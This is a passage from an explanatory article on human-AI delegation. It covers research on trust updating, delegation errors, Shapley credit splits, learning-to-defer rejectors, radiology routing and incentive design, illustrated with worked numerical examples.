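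Biswas and colleagues traced how such beliefs develop. Their 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on 30 questions in random order, ten each about grammar, travel plans and pictures. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

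Someone who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rational behaviour, since the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, because a person who knows nothing about an AI's travel planning can reasonably take some guidance from how well it handles grammar. Some of the link may also reflect lasting differences between people, because those who generally trusted automation started every task with higher expectations.

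Participants also adjusted their beliefs in the right direction after each answer, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would require. Suppose someone starts the grammar task believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, and gives this belief as much weight as ten past answers. The AI then gets three of ten questions right. Bayes' rule would lower the belief to 50%, but an update half that size lowers it only to 60%. If the person would get 55% right alone, they should now answer the questions themselves, but they still expect the AI to do better.

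These beliefs affected delegation even after Biswas and colleagues accounted for people's self-confidence. In their model, each extra 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy raises the odds of delegating by about 21%. For example, one person might finish a task thinking the AI is right 80% of the time, while another thinks it is right 40% of the time. If the second person delegates the first question of the next task 50% of the time, the carry-over alone could make the first person delegate it about 56% to 58% of the time.

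*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also found that people reacted only mildly to an AI's mistakes. Its 577 participants each saw ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, where each success paid 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Someone who expected the same failure rate on the new diagrams and didn't mind risk would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on the instructions that participants wrote for the AI.

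Unlike in the crop experiment, it made little difference where the AI failed. People bid 23 cents after seeing failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing them on complex ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

### Dividing the credit between two improvements

Delegation and execution can affect each other even if nobody's behaviour changes. In the earlier batch of 100 items, the team scored 74, with 16 delegation errors and ten execution errors. Suppose an upgrade enables the AI to do five of the ten items that neither party could do. The person already delegates two of these to the AI but keeps the other three.

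Suppose the team also finds a better way to assign items, which corrects six of the 16 delegation errors and also sends those three items to the AI. Without the upgrade, moving the three items makes no difference, because both the human and the AI get them wrong.

| | Team score | Delegation errors | Execution errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 74 | 16 | 10 |
| Better allocation only | 80 | 10 | 10 |
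| Better AI only | 76 | 19 | 5 |
| Both | 85 | 10 | 5 |

The upgrade alone removes five execution errors but creates three delegation errors, because the person now keeps three items that only the AI can do. The two improvements gain 6 and 2 points separately but 11 together. The extra 3 points are the *interaction*:

*interaction = score with both − score with better allocation only − score with better AI only + original score = 85 − 80 − 76 + 74 = 3*

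How much credit each improvement gets depends on which comes first. Correcting the allocation first gains 6 points, and the upgrade then adds 5. Upgrading first gains 2 points, and correcting the allocation then adds 9. The total is 11 points either way, but allocation's share is 55% in the first order and 82% in the second. Kong and colleagues' split between neglect and undertrust likewise depends on the order of correction.

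The *Shapley split*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages each improvement's gain over all possible orders:

*allocation: (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5 points*

*execution: (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 points*

With two improvements, this gives each one its separate gain plus half of the interaction. The shares always add up to the total, and nobody has to choose an order. But splitting the interaction equally is a convention. The three extra right answers required both changes, and nothing in the records shows that each supplied half of them.

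The shares also depend on what counts as one improvement. Suppose the upgrade consists of new training data and sharper images, and neither helps without the other. If they are counted separately, there are three improvements and six possible orders. Allocation's average gain then falls to 7 points and the other two get 2 each, although the team did the same things and reached the same score.

An interaction can also be negative. If an item that only the person can do goes to the AI, the team can correct the error by sending the item to the person or by teaching the AI to do it, but doing both adds no further gain. If better allocation alone gained 6 points, a better AI alone gained 5, and both together gained 8, the interaction would be −3. Whichever improvement came first would get credit for the 3 points that either could gain.

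### When to report the interaction

The Shapley split is reasonable when both improvements have been made and someone needs a single figure for each, for instance to divide a bonus between the people who made them. It is a poor guide to what to do next. A manager who reads that execution is worth 3.5 points might pay for the upgrade alone and gain only 2. A manager who has already corrected the allocation might reject the upgrade because 3.5 points seems too little, when it would actually add 5.

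Anyone choosing between improvements therefore needs the separate gains and the interaction, here 6, 2 and +3. These figures are also needed when the interaction is negative or, as here, large compared with the separate gains, because an average wouldn't show that the improvements overlap or depend on each other. If one change has to come first, the gains in that order are more useful than an average that includes an impossible order. For example, a team can't learn how to assign work to a new AI until it has the AI.

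This analysis requires the team's score under all four arrangements. Someone who has only the scores before and after a combined change can report the 11-point gain but can't divide it into its parts. The interaction is also harder to measure than any single score because it combines the random error in all four. With 1,000 different items for each arrangement, its standard error would be about 2.6 points, so an interaction of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error to 1.3 points would take about 4,000 items per arrangement, though using the same items in all four would usually reduce that number.

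## What each kind of error calls for

Suppose that, in every hundred items, a new version of an AI can do five that neither the person nor the old version could do. In Fügener and colleagues' photograph experiment, people handed over a little under a fifth of the hard photographs, however hard they were. If people delegate to the new AI at the same rate, it will receive only about one of the five items. The team will gain about one point instead of a possible five, and the other four items will become delegation errors.

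The table applies this to the team from that experiment, rounding the hand-over rate to a fifth.

| | Accuracy (%) | Delegation errors (points) | Both-wrong items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 74.0 | 15.9 | 10.1 |
| AI learns the five items | 75.0 | 19.9 | 5.1 |
| Person learns the five items | 78.0 | 16.9 | 5.1 |
| AI learns them and receives all five | 79.0 | 15.9 | 5.1 |

Teaching the person to do the same five items would gain four points, because the person keeps four of them. Improving one party helps only on the items that party ends up doing, so the right remedy depends on whether delegation or execution errors are causing the loss.

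| Loss | Sign in the records | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount of delegation | Many more items wrongly kept than wrongly handed over, or the reverse | A different threshold; accurate figures for both parties' average scores |
| Wrong choice of items | Similar numbers wrongly kept and wrongly handed over | Better self-assessment; confidence for each item; automatic routing |
| Both-wrong items | Neither party's own answer is right | A better AI or a better-trained person; a third party; abstaining |
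| Wrong labels | Both parties give the same "wrong" answer, and a second check supports them | Relabelling |

### Delegating more or delegating better

In the first worked example of 100 items, the pairing method attributes 12 of the 16 delegation errors to choosing the wrong items and the other four to delegating too little.

The photograph experiment had a similar balance, since delegating everything would have recovered only three of the 15.9 points lost to delegation errors. The delegation rules tested there gained little because they mostly changed how much was delegated.

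Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether information about the task and the AI leads to better delegation choices. They asked 240 people to predict whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education, occupation and working hours. Each participant decided which of 12 cases to delegate, without seeing the AI's answers, and then classified all 12 themselves.

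One group had no extra information. A second could look up how income varied with each attribute (for example, the share of people with a PhD who earned over $50,000). A third could look up how often the AI was right for each attribute, and a fourth could look up both. The table compares the last three groups with the first.

| Information available | Change in cases delegated (out of 12) | Change in team accuracy (points) |
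|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| AI accuracy | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Both | +0.7 | +7.2 |

Only the 7.2-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.003). A delegator has to compare two chances of success, so it makes sense that information about one party wasn't enough. Knowing that the AI is right about 75% of people with PhDs doesn't help someone who has no idea how well they would do themselves.

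More delegation can't explain the whole gain. Even if delegating the extra 0.7 cases had always turned a wrong answer into a right one, accuracy would have risen by only 5.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues credit better choices about what to delegate. But the income figures could also have improved execution by helping people classify the cases they kept. Because participants classified every case, a four-outcome table for each group could separate the two effects.

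### Explanations that lower overconfidence

Explaining how an AI works can also change how people judge themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, an article in *Information Systems Research*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of four apartments and could delegate any of the estimates to an AI. One group first saw charts showing how the AI's estimates depended on features such as floor space and year of construction.

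An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price. Agents without the charts expected to get 54% right but got 11%. Those with the charts expected 44% and got 14%, so their overconfidence was 29 points instead of 43, mainly because they expected to get fewer right. They also delegated 54% of the apartments, compared with 41% for the other group.

The average error, counting both the agents' and the AI's estimates, was €335,426 without the charts and €183,929 with them. The extra delegation alone would probably explain about a third of this €151,000 difference. Agents without the charts were off by an average of €477,712 on the apartments they kept, while the AI's average error was €113,524, so delegating another 13% of apartments at random would reduce the overall average error by roughly €47,000. The agents with the charts seem to have delegated the apartments they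 would have misjudged most, although a few expensive apartments can have a large effect on averages like these.

The agents might instead have learned from the charts how to price apartments. To check this, the researchers had them make one of the four delegation decisions before seeing any details of the apartment. When agents kept such an apartment, those who had seen the charts priced it no better than those who hadn't. This suggests that they hadn't learned to price apartments, but the estimate is imprecise because each agent made only one such decision.

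Even with the charts, the agents would have done better to delegate every apartment to the AI. Assigning each apartment to whichever of the two, agent or AI, had the closer estimate would have reduced the average error to €92,450, so about half of the remaining error was delegation loss.

In the second experiment, a final sample of 152 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans and stated their confidence for each loan. Explanations raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1% and accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. If the whole gain came from the extra delegated loans, about half of those loans went from wrong to right. The comparable figure for the enforced rule in the photograph experiment was 13%.

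Explanations still did little to help people tell easy loans from hard ones. Confidence fell from 67.5% to 61.0% on the hard loans and from 69.8% to 66.2% on the easy ones, so the gap grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points. In an earlier test, people correctly judged 46.2% of the hard loans and 80.5% of the easy ones, a gap of 34 points.

People were already underconfident about the easy loans, and the explanations made this worse. *Knowing (Not) to Know* warns that some experts may start handing over work they do well. It suggests AI literacy training to counter this, but neither experiment tested such training. Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's reasoning differed from their own, so an explanation may be of little help to someone who makes the same mistakes as the AI.

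### Training the AI and the routing rule together

Automatic routing doesn't depend on people's judgement of themselves. In *learning to defer*, developers train an AI together with a *rejector*, a program that decides which items go to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard form of the joint loss:

*loss = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1(AI wrong on x) + r(x) × 1(person wrong on x)]*

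Here r(x) is 1 if item x goes to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it, and 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each item therefore adds only the error of whoever receives it. If an item goes to the person, the AI's mistake on it adds nothing.

This can make a less accurate AI the better choice. Suppose a team answers yes-or-no questions about photographs, half showing household objects and half showing dogs. The developers can build either of two AIs.

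| | Objects (%) | Dogs (%) | Alone (%) | With a person who does the objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90 | 60 | 75 | |
| All-round AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Dog specialist | 50 | 95 | 72.5 | 92.5 |

The specialist AI makes more mistakes alone, so ordinary training would favour the all-round AI. The joint loss favours the specialist because most of its extra mistakes are on objects that the person will handle.

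The trade-off arises because the AI has limited capacity and training data. Mou and colleagues' formulas imply that without these limits, it would give the most likely answer to every item, whether or not a person was there to help. Developers of a very capable model may therefore gain more from a good rejector than from retraining the model.

Training can't easily minimise the joint loss directly. A small change to the AI usually leaves the number of errors the same, so it gives no hint of which way to adjust. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a smooth substitute. The network has one output for each label and another for "defer", and the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1:

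*substitute loss = −log p(correct label) − 1(person right) × log p(defer)*

The first term rewards the network for putting probability on the correct label. The second rewards it for putting probability on "defer", but only for training items that the person got right.

Suppose that, for some kind of photograph, the most likely label is correct 70% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time. The substitute loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these chances, which gives 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for that label and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for "defer". Because "defer" has the larger output, the photograph goes to the person. With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising the substitute loss therefore assigns each item to either the model or the person, whichever is more likely to be right given the network's input.

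Developers can also account for the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for deferring to a multiple of the person's error plus a fixed amount. If the fixed amount is 0.15 of an error, the AI would keep the photograph in the example, because the person's advantage is only 0.10. If the developers can't retrain the AI, they can add a rejector to it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) shows that the best rule in this case is to defer when the AI's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a set threshold.

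### Results with radiologists

Most tests of learning to defer have used simulated people. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The study kept the AI fixed and trained only the rejector. It also tested a third option, sending the case to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

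| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9 |
| AI alone | 92.0 |
| Radiologists who see the AI's prediction | 92.3 |
| Best rejector with two options | 92.0 |
| Best rejector with three options | 97.5 |

The two-option rejector scored no higher than the AI alone, while the three-option rejector scored over five points higher and sent 38% of cases to radiologists. The three-option rejector did just as well when its only input was the condition in question, with no information about the X-ray. Most of its gain therefore came from learning the best option for each condition, which a hospital could write down as a short list.

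The 97.5% is the best of 40 combinations of rejector and input, tested on a small set of images, so it may be somewhat too high. Sun and colleagues also pooled the readings of several radiologists, which hides differences between them. A rejector trained with a formal learning-to-defer loss reached only 94.4%, less than a simple network that predicted whether each option would be right.

The two-option rejector did better on two larger collections of X-rays, gaining 4.0 and 1.3 points over the better of the human and the AI. But for these collections, the researchers simulated the AI's answers by flipping correct answers at random, at a different rate for each condition. This leaves out any tendency for the same X-rays to be hard for both the human and the AI.

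A rejector can also become outdated if the person's accuracy changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their rejector takes account of whether the person's recent answers were right. In tests on photographs, X-rays and hate speech, it did better than rejectors that ignore time, though the experts were simulated.

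### Items that neither party is likely to get right

When the human and the AI are both wrong on an item, the team can improve one of them, bring in another expert, or leave the item unanswered. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends learning to defer to several experts, each with their own cost. Leaving items unanswered is called *selective prediction*, which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes as rejecting an item at a specified cost.

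Suppose the AI has a 55% chance of labelling a blurred photograph correctly, the person 50% and a specialist 80%. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1, the specialist's fee is equivalent to a loss of 0.10, and leaving the photograph unlabelled is a loss of 0.40. The expected losses are 0.45 for the AI, 0.50 for the person, 0.30 for the specialist and 0.40 for abstaining, so the photograph should go to the specialist. If the fee rises to 0.25, the specialist's expected loss becomes 0.45 and the team should abstain. Because abstaining doesn't produce a right answer, it helps only when a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

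It makes sense to check the labels before paying for any of this, because an AI trained on faulty labels would learn their errors.

### Designing an AI for the items people hand over

In learning to defer, a program decides who does what. Greenwood and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the person decides and the designer can change only the AI. As in the hidden-driveway example, the person makes one choice for each category of situations that look the same. The designer tries to build the AI that works best on the categories the person will delegate to it.

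One of their numerical examples can be retold with a shopping agent. Only the user knows which of four kinds of purchase they are making, and only the agent knows which of four states the market is in. All 16 combinations are equally likely. The right price depends on both the purchase and the market, and the loss is the squared difference between the price paid and the right price.

| Purchase | Right price in markets 1, 2, 3 and 4 | User's loss | All-purpose agent's loss | Specialised agent's loss |
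|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B | 0, 8, 40, 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| C | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| D | 8, 0, 40, 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |

The all-purpose agent pays the average right price in each market: 14, 12, 40 and 10. The user hands over purchases A, B and D and makes purchase C alone, so the team's average loss is 54.5. The agent never handles C, but C is still included in the averages and raises its prices. If the designer leaves C out, the prices become 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the team's average loss falls to 5.3. The team does better with this specialised agent even though the agent by itself has a higher average loss than the all-purpose one, 268 compared with 202.

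The designer must choose which categories the agent should serve. With four categories there are 16 possible sets, but with 30 there are over a billion. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. But they find fast methods for some cases. In one, the right action is the sum of a part that depends on what the user sees and a part that depends on what the agent sees, and the two vary independently.

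A designer could also release an all-purpose agent, see what people use it for, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This process always converges, but not always to the best agent. In one example, it ends with an agent that serves two categories, while the best agent serves only a third category and acts almost the opposite way. In simulations of simpler tasks, the process came close to the best possible loss as the number of features grew.

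Trying to maximize how much people use an agent can also harm the team. A company might build an agent that people use for every category, when they would be better off with one that did fewer things well.

### When fixing one error makes another worse

A specialised AI increases the expected loss from some delegation errors. If the shopper mistakenly delegates purchase C to the AI, the expected loss is 1,049 with the specialised agent and 590 with the all-purpose one. The specialised agent is still better for the team unless the shopper makes this mistake more than 43% of the time. In the model, people know whether they or the AI does better in each category, so a designer should first check how often real users get this wrong.

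A specialised AI may also lose people's trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that an AI trained to help where people are weak gets worse where they are strong. People then see it contradict them on questions they feel sure about, so they ignore it when they need help. In the paper's model, people keep their own answer when they are confident. Otherwise, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with their confident answers.

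In the yes-or-no questions about photographs, this could shrink the dog specialist's advantage over the all-round AI from 7.5 points to 1.4. Suppose the person now receives advice on every photograph, is confident only about the objects, and makes mistakes independently of the AI. They agree with the all-round AI on 74% of the objects but with the specialist on only 50%, so they follow the specialist on half of the dogs. The team then scores 83.8% with the specialist and 82.4% with the all-round AI.

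One response is to hide the specialist's weak answers from the person. If a program sends the objects straight to the person, the person never sees the AI get them wrong. This works for delegation, but not when the person reviews everything.

Amin, Yin and Khanna propose training two models, one to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be right where they are unsure. For each item, people see the answer of whichever model is more confident. In a test with photographs of objects and dogs, the team scored 75.1% with both models, 69.1% with an ordinary AI and 70.0% with only the second model.

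However, the people in this test were simulated, and their trust followed the rule in the model. The combined AI was also right 82.6% of the time by itself, so its team would have scored 7.5 points higher by always following it. An AI that learns to agree with confident people will also agree with their confident mistakes. This may increase people's trust in its other answers while leaving those mistakes uncorrected.

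People can also delegate too much without misjudging anyone's ability. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing or checking the work. In the paper's illustration, a right answer is worth 8 to the worker and a wrong one costs 6. Suppose the worker is right 75% of the time, doing the task by hand costs 2 in effort, and they can't spot the AI's mistakes. The worker's expected payoffs are:

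- *by hand:* 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5
- *using an AI that is right 55% of the time:* 0.55 × 8 − 0.45 × 6 = 1.7
- *using an AI that is right 65% of the time:* 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

With the weaker AI, the worker does the task by hand and is right 75% of the time. With the better AI, the worker delegates everything and accuracy falls to 65%. By the odds standard, the upgrade causes a delegation loss of ten percentage points. Training in self-assessment wouldn't help, because the worker already knows all the chances. Better checking skills can lower accuracy in the same way if they make delegation attractive before the worker can catch enough of the AI's mistakes.

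Huang and colleagues therefore look at incentives. In the example, the worker would go back to doing the task by hand if a right answer were worth more than 14, up from 8. But paying an extra 6 for each right answer costs the employer 4.5 on average, while the employer loses only 2 from the worker's switch, by the paper's figures. The employer could also pay workers for checks it can observe, which in the model leads more of them to check the AI's work. These results are theoretical, so an employer would need to try the payment on a small scale and measure whether accuracy rises enough to cover it.
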